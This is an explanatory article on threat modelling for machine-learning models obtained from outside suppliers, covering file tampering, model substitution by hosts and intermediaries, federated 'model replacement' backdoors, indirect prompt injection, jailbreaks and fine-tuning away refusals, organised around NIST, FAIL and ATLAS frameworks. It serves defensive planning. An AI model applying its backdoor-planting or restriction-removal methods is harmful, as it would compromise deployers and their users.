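# Threat models for machine-learning models supplied by third parties: replacement, hidden behaviour and misuse

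## What changes when someone else supplies the model

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Software teams have written threat models for years, but writing one is harder for an organisation that builds on somebody else's machine-learning model. The organisation did not watch the training and often cannot see the machine that runs the model. Even if it has all the model's files, it cannot reliably determine from them what the model will do.

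In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partner agencies abroad describe a model as a structure that turns inputs into outputs using patterns learned from training data. Predictive models assign a label or number to an input, such as "spam" or a credit score. Generative models produce new content, and the best-known are the large language models behind chatbots. Both store what they have learned as numbers called weights, often billions of them.

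Training sets the numbers in a model, called its weights. A program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For a large language model, this usually starts with pre-training on enormous amounts of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, which adapts the model to a task or teaches it to refuse certain requests. Inference is running the finished model on a new input. Inference ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged, so an attacker who can only send inputs has to work with the model as it is, while an attacker who can fine-tune the model can change its weights.

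### What a delivery contains

The weights need code to run. They come with architecture code, which defines the model's layers and how numbers pass through them, and loading code, which reads the file into memory. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts input text into numbered pieces and turns the model's output numbers back into text. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the application's developer places ahead of whatever the user types. The supplier may provide one, the deployer may write its own, and a hosted service may use one that the deployer never sees.

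Any of these parts can carry an attack, and some of the attacks have little to do with machine learning. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, lets a file run arbitrary code when a program opens it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry project under the standards body OASIS, recommends that organisations ban such formats. New Zealand's NCSC adds that attackers can put malicious code in an installation script or a preprocessing step, where it runs with hardly any action by the user. More crudely, an attacker can change the system prompt, which alters the model's answers but not its weights, so a check of the weights will not detect the change.

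A programmer can read a suspicious line of code and work out what it does, but nobody can do that with a single weight among billions because, as the Coalition for Secure AI explains, a network's knowledge is spread across all its connections. This makes backdoors possible. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is something the attacker chose in advance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the attacker's label. It notes that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or ordinary users would set it off and notice.

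The trigger need not look like tampering, though. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) studies "semantic backdoors", whose trigger is an ordinary feature of an unaltered input. For example, a classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Once the backdoor is planted, the attacker need do nothing more, because other people's unaltered photographs will set it off.

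### Three delivery routes

Downloading is the most open way to obtain a model. The deployer (the organisation that uses the model in its own product or process) takes the files from a hub, a site such as Hugging Face where suppliers publish models, and runs them on its own machines. It can inspect the weights, the code and the tokenizer. If it also secures its copy, no outsider can change the model remotely without being noticed.

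Before a model is downloaded, its supplier may have trained in a backdoor, or someone may have taken over the supplier's account and uploaded a different file. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists fine-tuned models on hubs among the carriers of trigger-activated behaviour. The Coalition for Secure AI describes how badly set storage permissions can let a malicious insider rewrite the weights, a change that affects every downstream application. New Zealand's NCSC points out that a matching checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, confirms that the copy is the one the source published but does not show whether the file was changed before publication.

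On the second route, the supplier keeps the model and sells access through an API, an interface that lets the deployer's software send requests over the internet and receive answers. The deployer has no weights to inspect. It sees only outputs and, on some services, log-probabilities, which show how likely each token (a word or part of a word) was according to the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what eleven providers exposed in March 2025. Seven returned log-probabilities, ranging from a single token at Together.ai and Cohere to the top 20 at OpenAI and DeepSeek. The other four, including Anthropic, returned none. That list is well over a year old, and providers do withdraw such features. Several cut back a related control after researchers used it to reconstruct more of a model's internal output than the providers had meant to reveal.

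The supplier can change a hosted model at any moment, and so can anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems. The change may be routine. Cai and colleagues mention load balancing, where a busy service sends some requests to a less busy variant of the model. The deployer learns of a change if the supplier announces it or if the answers shift enough for someone to notice.

Sometimes the host is a separate company that runs a model whose weights are public. The deployer is then somewhat better off, because it can download the same weights and compare the answers. However, *API-TAIL* (2026) observes that an honest host may run the named model differently from how an auditor would, so the answers may differ only because the settings do.

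An intermediary adds another organisation between the deployer and the model. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists sensible reasons for developers to use resellers, routers and gateways: managing keys, cutting costs, falling back to another model when one fails, and hiding the differences between hosts behind one address. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a service works. The deployer's software sends it a model name, messages, instructions, tool permissions and settings. The service chooses where to forward the request, then returns an answer with a model name and a token count.

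Encryption protects a request separately on each leg of its journey, and the intermediary decrypts it in between. The intermediary can then rewrite the instructions, pick another model or edit the answer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that a malicious router can also copy secrets out of the traffic or alter a tool call, the part of an answer that tells software to take some action. The deployer can check its answers and bills, but the intermediary controls both the model name in the answer and the figures on the bill. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reported evidence consistent with deceptive model claims at some of the unofficial services it audited.

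Some of the changes intermediaries make are a legitimate part of their business, such as converting formats, reusing stored answers and switching to a fallback model that the customer has accepted. Wu and colleagues note that when several intermediaries handle one request, the final answer may show that something went wrong without showing who caused it.

### The parties

Vassilev and colleagues observe that in generative AI, more than in predictive AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. Seven roles cover most arrangements.

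| Party | What it does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Trains or publishes the model | Weights and code before release; everything, at any time, on its own API |
| Hub | Stores and distributes model files | The file that a download delivers |
| Host | Runs the model and answers requests | The model, its settings and its answers |
| Intermediary | Passes requests between deployer and host | Requests, choice of model, answers, reported usage |
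| Deployer | Puts the model to work | Its own instructions and tools, and its own copy of the weights if it has one |
| User | Sends requests through the deployer's product | The input |
| Outside author | Writes web pages, emails or documents that reach the model | That content |

One company can fill more than one of these roles. A supplier with its own API is also a host, and a cloud company may be a host to one customer and an intermediary to another. New Zealand's NCSC warns that outside services can leave it unclear who is responsible for which part of security, which is a good reason to start a threat model by naming the party in each role. Damage can also come through an honest party, since an intruder who gets into a supplier's storage has the supplier's powers for as long as the access lasts.

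Newcomers tend to leave out the outside author, who has no account and never sends a request. But a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, so a sentence on a web page can act as a command when an application feeds that page to the model. Similarly, if a company's assistant summarises incoming email, everyone who knows the email address has a small amount of influence over the assistant.

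### The four parts of a threat model

A usable threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and timing, which closely match the headings in NIST's taxonomy. "Hackers might attack the model" is too vague because it doesn't give enough detail to choose a defence.

The attacker's goal is to cause wrong answers, stop the service, steal data, or get outputs that the owner has tried to block. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model and its defences, from a full copy of the weights to only the product's name. Access is what the attacker can read or alter. Timing is whether the attack happens before release, between release and loading, or while the system is running.

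*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* summarises its threat model for supply-chain attacks in one line. The attacker sits in the supply chain, has full knowledge at training or build time, targets the system's integrity (its ability to produce the outputs it should), and leaves a change that persists in the deployed system. The survey's "position" heading covers much of what access covers, and "persistence" records how long the effect lasts. The summary helps rule out defences that do nothing against this attacker, such as limits on how many requests a user may send, because the attacker's work is finished before the first request arrives.

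### Three meanings of "model replacement"

Two terms cause confusion in nearly every discussion of this subject. "Model replacement" is the more confusing one because people use it for three different attacks.

One kind of replacement is file replacement, in which somebody swaps or alters a model file before the deployer loads it. The deployer can check for this by comparing the file with the supplier's original, if the supplier has published something to compare it with.

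Replacement can also mean that a host or an intermediary answers requests with a model other than the one it advertised, which researchers call model substitution. Cai and colleagues list the usual substitutes as a smaller model of the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantised version, whose weights the host has rounded to save memory. The substitution may also be partial. *API-TAIL* models a dishonest endpoint as one that sends each request to the substitute with probability ρ and to the genuine model otherwise. A small ρ is tempting because it still saves money, and it is hard to detect because most answers still come from the genuine model.

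The remaining sense comes from federated learning, in which many participants train one joint model without pooling their data. In each round a server sends the current joint model, $G^t$, to some of the $n$ participants. Each trains it locally into a model $L_i^{t+1}$ and returns the difference. The server then computes

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i \left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate that controls how far each round moves the joint model. Suppose an attacker among the participants wants the joint model to become some backdoored model $X$. The attacker returns the difference $X - G^t$ multiplied by $n/\eta$. The server's own factor of $\eta/n$ cancels the multiplication, and if the honest updates are small, as they tend to be late in training, the new joint model is roughly $X$.

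Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this attack model replacement in 2018. In their experiments, one attacker taking part in a single round brought the joint model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while poisoning the training data took 400. It is less certain how often anyone could do this outside a laboratory, and *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls the method highly effective but less realistic in practical federated systems.

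For a deployer, the federated attack is model poisoning, a malicious change to the weights. It matters only if the supplier trained the model jointly with others. In that case, the attack puts the backdoor in the genuine file, so the checksum will still match.

### Three meanings of "misuse"

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues uses the narrow sense of misuse, in which an attacker gets around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on a model, such as training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The attacker may be a paying customer who is entitled to use the service but not to obtain the restricted output. The methods available depend heavily on how the model is delivered. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, while someone with only an API account normally has to get around them with prompts, unless the supplier also sells fine-tuning.

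"Misuse" can also mean use without permission, for example by someone with a stolen API key. The Coalition for Secure AI treats this as a failure of the systems that check identity and permissions, with exposed data and abuse of computing resources as the likely results. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this kind of misuse, because the thief's requests may all be harmless.

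In its loosest sense, misuse means using a model outside its intended purpose. For example, a manager might use a tool the company bought for summarising meetings to rank job applicants. Nobody has evaded a restriction or stolen a password, but the harm may be worse than in either of those cases. A threat model is unsuitable here because there is no attacker whose knowledge and access it could describe. A rule about what the tool is for, and someone responsible for enforcing it, would help more.

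## Describing the attacker: goal, knowledge, access and timing

### Goal

If a threat involves an attacker, the threat model starts with what that attacker wants. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) separates the motive (money, espionage, revenge, fame) from the goal (theft, vandalism, sabotage). For a deployer, the most useful goal names a result in its own business. "Get a false invoice paid" is better than "fool the classifier", because the model is only one of the obstacles between the attacker and the money. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism of research, arguing that real attackers want more than to evade a model, so a threat model should cover the whole system around it.

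Vassilev and colleagues define the technical category by what the attacker damages. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system promptly and reliably, for example by sending inputs that take unusually long to process. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system fail at its intended task and produce outputs that serve the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information. Privacy here covers company secrets as well as personal data, so this category includes stealing a model's weights and extracting the internal documents that a chatbot consults. Generative systems have a fourth category, misuse enablement, which is misuse in the narrow sense.

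An attacker who causes wrong predictions may be attacking a model's integrity or its availability, depending on the goal. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, treat a flood of wrong predictions as an attack on availability, since nobody can use a credit-scoring model that is wrong most of the time. A rival might cause such a flood to make the lender switch the model off, whereas an applicant who wants one loan approved is attacking integrity.

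NIST's index of attacks also lists supply-chain attacks next to these goals, so a deployer who copies the headings into a form may record the supply chain as a goal. (NIST has since reported an error on page x of Vassilev et al., where the index begins.) The supply chain is a route of attack, and someone who tampers with a model before release still wants one of the results above. Model theft is often a step towards a stronger attack, so the deployer should also record what the thief would do with the copy.

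### Knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues recognise three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses before training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as ordinary users. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

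These labels are too coarse for planning. By the strict definition, someone who downloads an open-weight model is a grey-box attacker unless the supplier also published the training data. Yet Vassilev and colleagues elsewhere describe open-weight models as readily giving white-box access. The term "black-box" is also used inconsistently. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) point to two papers that used related terms for attackers with quite different knowledge. One paper's black-box attacker knew every feature the model used (a feature is a measured property of the input, such as which system calls a program makes), while the other's had only the raw data.

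It is safer to state specific facts about the attacker, such as "Has the weights and the tokenizer, has not seen our system prompt, knows that we filter inputs but not how." This takes one line and leaves much less room for argument. Bitton and colleagues offer a finer scale that works as a checklist. It runs from complete knowledge of the pipeline down through knowledge of the exact model, the algorithm and its hyperparameters, the algorithm alone, the training data, and the data's statistical properties, to knowledge only of what the model is for.

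### Where the scheme came from

Breier and colleagues trace the first ideas on threat modelling for machine learning to *Can machine learning be secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley (AsiaCCS 2006). Early work concentrated on intrusion detection because most of the models under attack at that time were used for it. The Berkeley group's most durable distinction is between two kinds of influence, causative and exploratory. A causative attack manipulates the training data to change what the model learns, while an exploratory attack exploits the finished model without interfering with its training.

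Barreno, Nelson and colleagues extended the work in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), published in the journal *Machine Learning*. They used their framework to survey known attacks and showed how it could guide new ones against SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. Other researchers adopted the vocabulary. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for example, defines poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially crafted points into the training data. NIST divides attacks in much the same way, into training-time and deployment-time attacks.

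Suciu and colleagues thought that later papers had become careless about what their attackers could plausibly know and do. Their answer, the FAIL model, describes an attacker along four dimensions: features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Write an input as a list of features, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Two of the dimensions are then subsets of that list:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{x_i : x_i \text{ is readable}\}, \qquad W = \{x_i : x_i \text{ is writable}\}.$$

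Feature knowledge is $\mathcal{R}$, the features the attacker knows. Leverage is $W$, the features the attacker can modify. Algorithm knowledge is $A'$, the learning method the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the victim's method $A$. Instance knowledge is $S'$, the labelled training examples the attacker holds, which may be only part of the victim's training set or a rough imitation of it. The more $A'$ and $S'$ differ from the victim's method and training set, the less accurately the attacker's trial runs predict the effect of the real attack.

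Suciu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a commercial malware detector. Its architecture may be public while its training data is private, and the detector may combine features that anyone can look up with undisclosed ones, such as a program's reputation score. No single label, whether white-box, grey-box or black-box, describes an attacker on that system. They suggest questions for each dimension, including which features the owner could keep secret, whether the attacker knows all or part of the training set, which features the attacker can modify, and what side effects those modifications have. For example, an attacker who posts tweets to change how often certain words appear also changes every feature that counts tweets.

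Language models have no neat list of features, but the division between readable and writable also works well for the parts of a prompt. For example, a stranger who emails a company can write the body of one message that its assistant will summarise. The stranger cannot write the system prompt and probably cannot read it or the other messages in the inbox. Saying that $W$ is small and $\mathcal{R}$ is hardly larger describes this attacker better than "black-box" does.

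In the FAIL paper, Suciu and colleagues checked whether published attack papers stated the attacker's limits on every relevant dimension. They recorded each missing limit as an implicit assumption. Deployers can review their own threat models the same way, because a blank field usually means that nobody thought about it.

### Access

NIST calls the attacker's access "capabilities". Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for predictive systems and four for generative ones, with some overlap. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to a model from an outside supplier.

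| Capability | System type | What the attacker can do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Both | Insert or modify training examples | Supplier, data vendors, owners of websites that the supplier copies |
| Label control (NIST's "label limit" marks its absence) | Predictive | Choose the labels on those examples | Labelling contractors, but seldom a stranger who submits a sample |
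| Model control | Both | Change the weights | Supplier, host, an intruder in either one's storage |
| Source code control | Predictive | Change the learning algorithm or its libraries | Supplier, maintainers of open-source packages |
| Testing data control | Predictive | Alter the inputs to a finished model | Users, or a person standing in front of a camera |
| Resource control | Generative | Alter documents or web pages that the model reads while running | Outside authors |
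| Query access | Both | Send inputs and read outputs | Users, anyone with an account or a stolen key |

Query access varies in how much the caller can control and see. Some services let the caller adjust how random the output is or make particular tokens more or less likely, and some return log-probabilities with the text. Bitton and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees a score for every possible answer from one who sees only the final decision. A deployer often chooses the level of access its own users get. For example, a loan website that shows "declined" reveals much less than one that shows "declined, 48.7%".

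Every access entry should specify "read", "write" or both, because "access" alone can mean either. Bitton and colleagues define training data access without specifying which they mean, then explain in their descriptions of poisoning that the attacker must be able to write to the dataset. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who cannot modify the weights or the training data may still need to read them to mount a stronger attack.

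### Two people with opposite strengths

If a company runs an unmodified open-weight language model behind a customer-service page, a user can download the same weights and compute gradients on his own machine. Gradients show how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's output, so he can use them to search for an input that produces the answer he wants. He then sends the company only the input that worked, so its logs contain no record of the search.

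An attacker who has downloaded the open weights of a company's model knows almost everything about the model, but he has the same access to the company's system as any other customer. He can retrain his own copy until it no longer refuses anything, but this doesn't change the company's copy. Vassilev and colleagues count openly accessible weights as a source of model control, so a threat model that grants "model control" has to specify which copy the attacker controls. The attacker also lacks the company's system prompt and knows nothing about its filters, so tests on his own copy may mislead him. Limiting how many requests he can send does little good because he has already searched for attacks on his own copy. It is more effective to limit the actions that the model's output can trigger.

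An operations employee at a company that hosts models for others might manage the storage and be able to overwrite the weights file, even though she has never trained a model and doesn't know what the weights do. She can delete the file, restore an out-of-date version, or put in a different model. Breier and colleagues class this kind of tampering with a model's storage as an attack on the execution environment and note that it can damage both integrity and availability. The employee could not design a backdoor, but she could copy in a file that already has one.

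Narrower write permissions would stop an attacker who uses her write access to replace the model. Requiring a second person to approve each replacement would also stop her, but keeping the architecture secret would not. A log she cannot edit would at least identify her afterwards.

A single line for "attacker strength" in the host's threat model would not capture the difference between these two people. They are hard to rank, and a team might rate both "medium" even though almost no defence stops both. They might also cooperate. The user could pay the employee to load his retrained copy, and the pair would then have both the knowledge and the write access, while each alone had only one.

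### Timing

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into those during training and those against a deployed model, and they put malicious additions by a supplier under training. That division suits an organisation that trains its own models, but it leaves no obvious place for an attacker who replaces a finished file on a hub shortly before the deployer downloads it. A deployer can describe timing better by using events that it can date: the supplier's release, its own download, each loading of the file, and each request. Each update starts the sequence again. Bitton and colleagues observe that production systems retrain and replace models frequently and automatically, so a check on the first version is soon out of date. On a hosted service the deployer does not see most of these events, so the accurate entry for timing is "at any moment".

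An attack can happen long before it causes harm. For example, an attacker may damage availability during training, but users feel the effect only after deployment. To use a backdoor, the attacker usually has to act twice, first to plant the behaviour and later to supply the trigger, so the defender has two chances to interfere. Ordinary inputs trigger semantic backdoors, so the attacker does not need to act again and the defender loses the second chance.

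### MITRE's kinds of model access

Many security teams will want to record access using the terms in *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATLAS groups techniques (ways of attacking) under tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage). In version 2026.07, the AI Model Access tactic ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where a system collects its data.

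Resilient Cyber's *Navigating AI Risks with ATLAS*, a newsletter article, lists four techniques under this tactic, using the older prefix "ML" where MITRE now writes "AI". PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Access*, an unofficial copy of the entry, also counts four:

- access to the model's inference API, where the attacker sends requests to the model directly;
- access through a product or service that uses the model somewhere inside it;
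- access to the physical environment, such as the street in front of a car's camera;
- full access to the model.

The first two matter most to a deployer, and an attacker can combine them. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* explains that many systems rely on the same models and therefore share vulnerabilities. An attacker can buy an ordinary account with the supplier, find a weakness in the model, and use it against every product built on that model. A deployer should therefore assume that attackers have practised on the supplier's API, even if its own product reveals very little.

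ATLAS is less helpful for describing the host's employee. MITRE treats full knowledge of the internals as a level of access, although the user and the employee show that knowledge and access are separate. ATLAS covers changes to the model elsewhere, listing poisoning the target model under AI Attack Staging and leaving manipulated models behind under Persistence. A team that fills in its access field from the four access techniques alone could easily leave out everyone with write permission.

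MITRE also labels each technique's maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. insidejob's *AI Model Inference API Access*, another unofficial copy, defines "Realized" as observed in real attacks. Both inference API access and the acquisition of public AI artifacts, which include models, carry that label. The label shows that attackers have obtained this access and these artifacts, but not that they used them to compute anything sophisticated.

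### How strong an attacker to assume

Researchers and practitioners have disagreed for years about whether attackers actually compute anything sophisticated. Much of the research assumes an attacker who uses gradients. Calculating them exactly requires the model's weights, but Bitton and colleagues describe attacks that estimate gradients from the model's scores, and others that need only its final decisions. Alternatively, the attacker trains a surrogate (a stand-in model) on similar data, attacks the surrogate, and hopes that the result transfers to the target model.

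Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box testing because it shows how a system and its defences hold up against the worst case. Their caution is justified because nobody has security proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms comparable to those cryptographers have for some schemes under stated conditions. People therefore adopt most defences because they appear to work, and those appearances have often been misleading. Suciu and colleagues examined RONI, a defence that discards training examples which noticeably reduce a model's performance. RONI was designed on the assumption that the attacker could not see the training set, without considering what else the attacker might know. Their attack, StingRay, got past it even under that assumption. Other defences record queries and reject any that look too similar, to stop an attacker from probing step by step. Two of them, Blacklight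 and PIHA, had done very well in tests, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concludes that such defences remain insecure.

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attackers who use gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from such methods. They then studied data from a cybersecurity company's working phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks that phishers have used for decades. The paper's project page has screenshots of 100 such pages.

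Other cases from Apruzzese and colleagues show why crude methods succeed. Each layer of Facebook's spam detector mixes machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and the verdict is delayed, so an attacker learns little from each attempt. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608. However, the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, and both relied on what they already knew about phishing. Query counts don't measure this time and expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues also found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

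The phishing evidence is incomplete, though, because the team studied only pages that left the detector uncertain. An attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong would not have been among them. The team acknowledges the limits of its case. On its closing slide, it answers the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Other work supports the practitioners in particular settings. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found that unsophisticated attacks are more likely than sophisticated ones and just as hard to defend against. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, and objected that some were carried out by academics without malice or would have gained a real attacker nothing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based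 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that watch networks for intruders, argues that outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients and were never meant to query it.

That last argument depends on the weights being private, so it fails for a deployer running a published model, whose users can download the model and compute the gradients themselves. Even where the weights are private, the absence of gradients is only partly reassuring. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. Published success rates do not settle how well attacks without gradients work. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks with claimed success rates above 95% do less well against real cloud services. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024),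 in *SoK*, find that some attacks do notably better once the comparison accounts for how long they run on the attacker's own machine.

Which attacker a deployer should assume depends on the decision. If the question is whether to rely on a defence, especially where a failure could not be undone, the tester should know everything about the defence and try to break it. A defence that survives only because the tester didn't know how it works will fail once someone publishes an explanation. If the question is where to spend next year's security budget, the practitioners' evidence is the better guide. Attackers choose the easiest method that works, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only poorly informed attackers, since those are the common kind. Breier and colleagues' range of attackers, from hobbyists through activists and organised crime to states, is also useful for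 budgeting, because a company that sells garden furniture should expect different attackers from one that runs a power grid.

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker knows a lot about the system, because documentation leaks, employees change jobs, and a deployer cannot make anyone forget which model it uses. But an attacker gets write access only if someone grants it, loses it or fails to protect it. Each entry in the threat model that gives an attacker write access should therefore name the account, server or person it would come through, so that the deployer knows where to look first.

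## Deriving the attack categories from the assumptions

Once a threat model records what each attacker can read and change, the deployer can work out which kinds of attack to plan for instead of copying a list from another document. A category applies when the attacker has every capability it requires. Diagrams by Vassilev and colleagues provide most of the information needed, because they connect each class of attack to the capabilities it requires.

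### The rule as set inclusion

Let $C(a)$ be the set of capabilities that the threat model gives to attacker $a$. Attackers can often reach the same result by different routes, so let $\mathcal{N}(k)$ be the collection of capability sets that are each enough for category $k$. Then

$$k \text{ applies to } a \iff N \subseteq C(a) \text{ for at least one } N \in \mathcal{N}(k).$$

The symbol $\subseteq$ means that everything in $N$ is also in $C(a)$. If every route requires at least one item the attacker lacks, the deployer can leave the category out. The table gives the routes for six categories in terms of NIST's capabilities, where "input" means testing data control.

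| Category | Any one of these sets is enough |
|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input so that the model gets it wrong | {input} |
| Backdoor poisoning: planting behaviour that a trigger sets off | {training data, input}, {source code, input} or {model, input} |
| Model poisoning: maliciously changing the weights | {model} or {source code} |
| Model extraction: learning a model's weights or behaviour from its answers | {query} |
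| Indirect prompt injection: hiding instructions in content that the model reads | {resource} |
| Removing restrictions by fine-tuning | {model} |

Evasion requires the least from the attacker. Someone who sticks a pattern on a road sign controls an input to the model in every passing car but never sees the models' outputs. An attacker with query access chooses his own inputs and can see each output before trying again. NIST calls evasion with query access black-box evasion.

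According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs. They add that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the source code instead, particularly when the owner has outsourced the training. "Input" appears in all three sets because someone still has to present the trigger. A semantic backdoor doesn't require input control, because ordinary inputs already contain the trigger. With a language model, the trigger can also arrive in a document, so resource control can replace input control.

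Model poisoning usually involves direct access to the weights, but an attacker can also poison a model through the code. In the Dropout Attack, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as a supply-chain attack, the attacker manipulates the randomness in the training process to make the model less accurate on chosen classes.

The rule establishes only that an attack is not ruled out, and extraction illustrates this limit. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that queries cannot extract an exact copy of a model and that obtaining even a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard, meaning that no generally fast method is known. Partial extraction is possible, however, and researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models by sending carefully chosen queries. If the deployer runs an unmodified open-weight model, the category technically applies, but an attacker has nothing to steal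 because the weights are already public.

Whether the last two categories apply depends on the system. Nobody has resource control over an application that reads no outside content, so a deployer can rule out indirect prompt injection by designing the application not to read any. A copy of the model that a customer has fine-tuned affects the deployer's own system only if someone loads it there. A deployer that lets users fine-tune the model it serves gives them model control directly.

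Giving an attacker another capability never rules out an attack category. Two attackers who cooperate have the combined set $C(a) \cup C(b)$, which may allow an attack that neither could carry out alone. For example, a person who contributes training data can plant a backdoor, and a customer with an account can present the trigger. A deployer who checks attackers one at a time will miss this combined attack.

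*SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He et al., 2026) argues that such cooperation has an economic motive. An attacker looking for one input that fools a model may send many queries and discard nearly all the answers. Another attacker needs such answers to train a copy of the model, so the two can trade or share the cost of the queries.

### Seven attackers

Before applying the rule to hosts and intermediaries, the deployer has to add a capability that NIST's lists don't name. This capability, called "serving control" here, is the power to choose which model answers a request, or to rewrite a request or an answer in transit. A host that overwrites the weights has model control, but a host can forward a request to a cheaper model without changing any weights. Adding serving control to the list makes model substitution a seventh category, with the requirement {serving}.

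Each row below covers only the capabilities that come with the role. Any of these attackers may also open an ordinary account, in which case the first row's entries also apply to them.

| Attacker and capabilities | Evasion | Backdoor | Model poisoning | Extraction | Indirect injection | Restrictions removed by fine-tuning | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user: input, query | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
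| Author of content the model reads: resource | If the model classifies the content | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training-data contributor: training data | No | Needs a trigger | No | No | No | No | No |
| Supplier of a downloaded model: training data, source code, model | No | Needs a trigger | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hub intruder: model, source code | No | Needs a trigger | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
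| Host: input, query, resource, model, serving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediary: input, query, resource, serving | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

"Needs a trigger" means the attacker can plant the backdoor but cannot present the trigger to the model through that role alone. The attacker can overcome this with an account, an accomplice or a semantic trigger. Since accounts are usually easy to get, it is safest to read these cells as "yes".

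Query access also allows attacks that the columns don't show. An attacker can test whether a particular record was in the training data, slow the service down with inputs that take a lot of computation, extract the system prompt, or write a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions). Most of the ordinary user's attacks involve only requests he sends himself. Resource control adds only one category, but attacks in that category affect other people's sessions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the victim is often the application's own user.

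A stranger can gain control of training data more easily than the title "contributor" suggests. Publishers of large datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content. Attackers who cannot choose the labels on their examples have to use clean-label poisoning, in which the labels look right and only the content is malicious. Poisoned examples can also enter through the human feedback that developers use to train a model's behaviour, and can plant a word that works as a universal jailbreak. A contributor may therefore still be able to remove a model's restrictions, despite the "No" under fine-tuning in the contributor's row.

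The intermediary's row needs a similar warning, because an intermediary cannot poison the genuine model but can send requests to a poisoned one. Serving control therefore has much the same effect as model control for the traffic that passes through the intermediary. An intermediary also sees every customer's questions and answers, so it can collect material for extraction without paying for its own queries.

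Suppliers and hub intruders can also deliver malicious code with the model, an attack that doesn't depend on the model's answers. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) assumes an attacker who can create, modify and distribute model files, has no prior access to the victim's machine, and wants to take it over. The model in such a file may be excellent. A deployer should add "malicious code in the delivery" to both rows, although it is ordinary malware and belongs to none of the seven categories.

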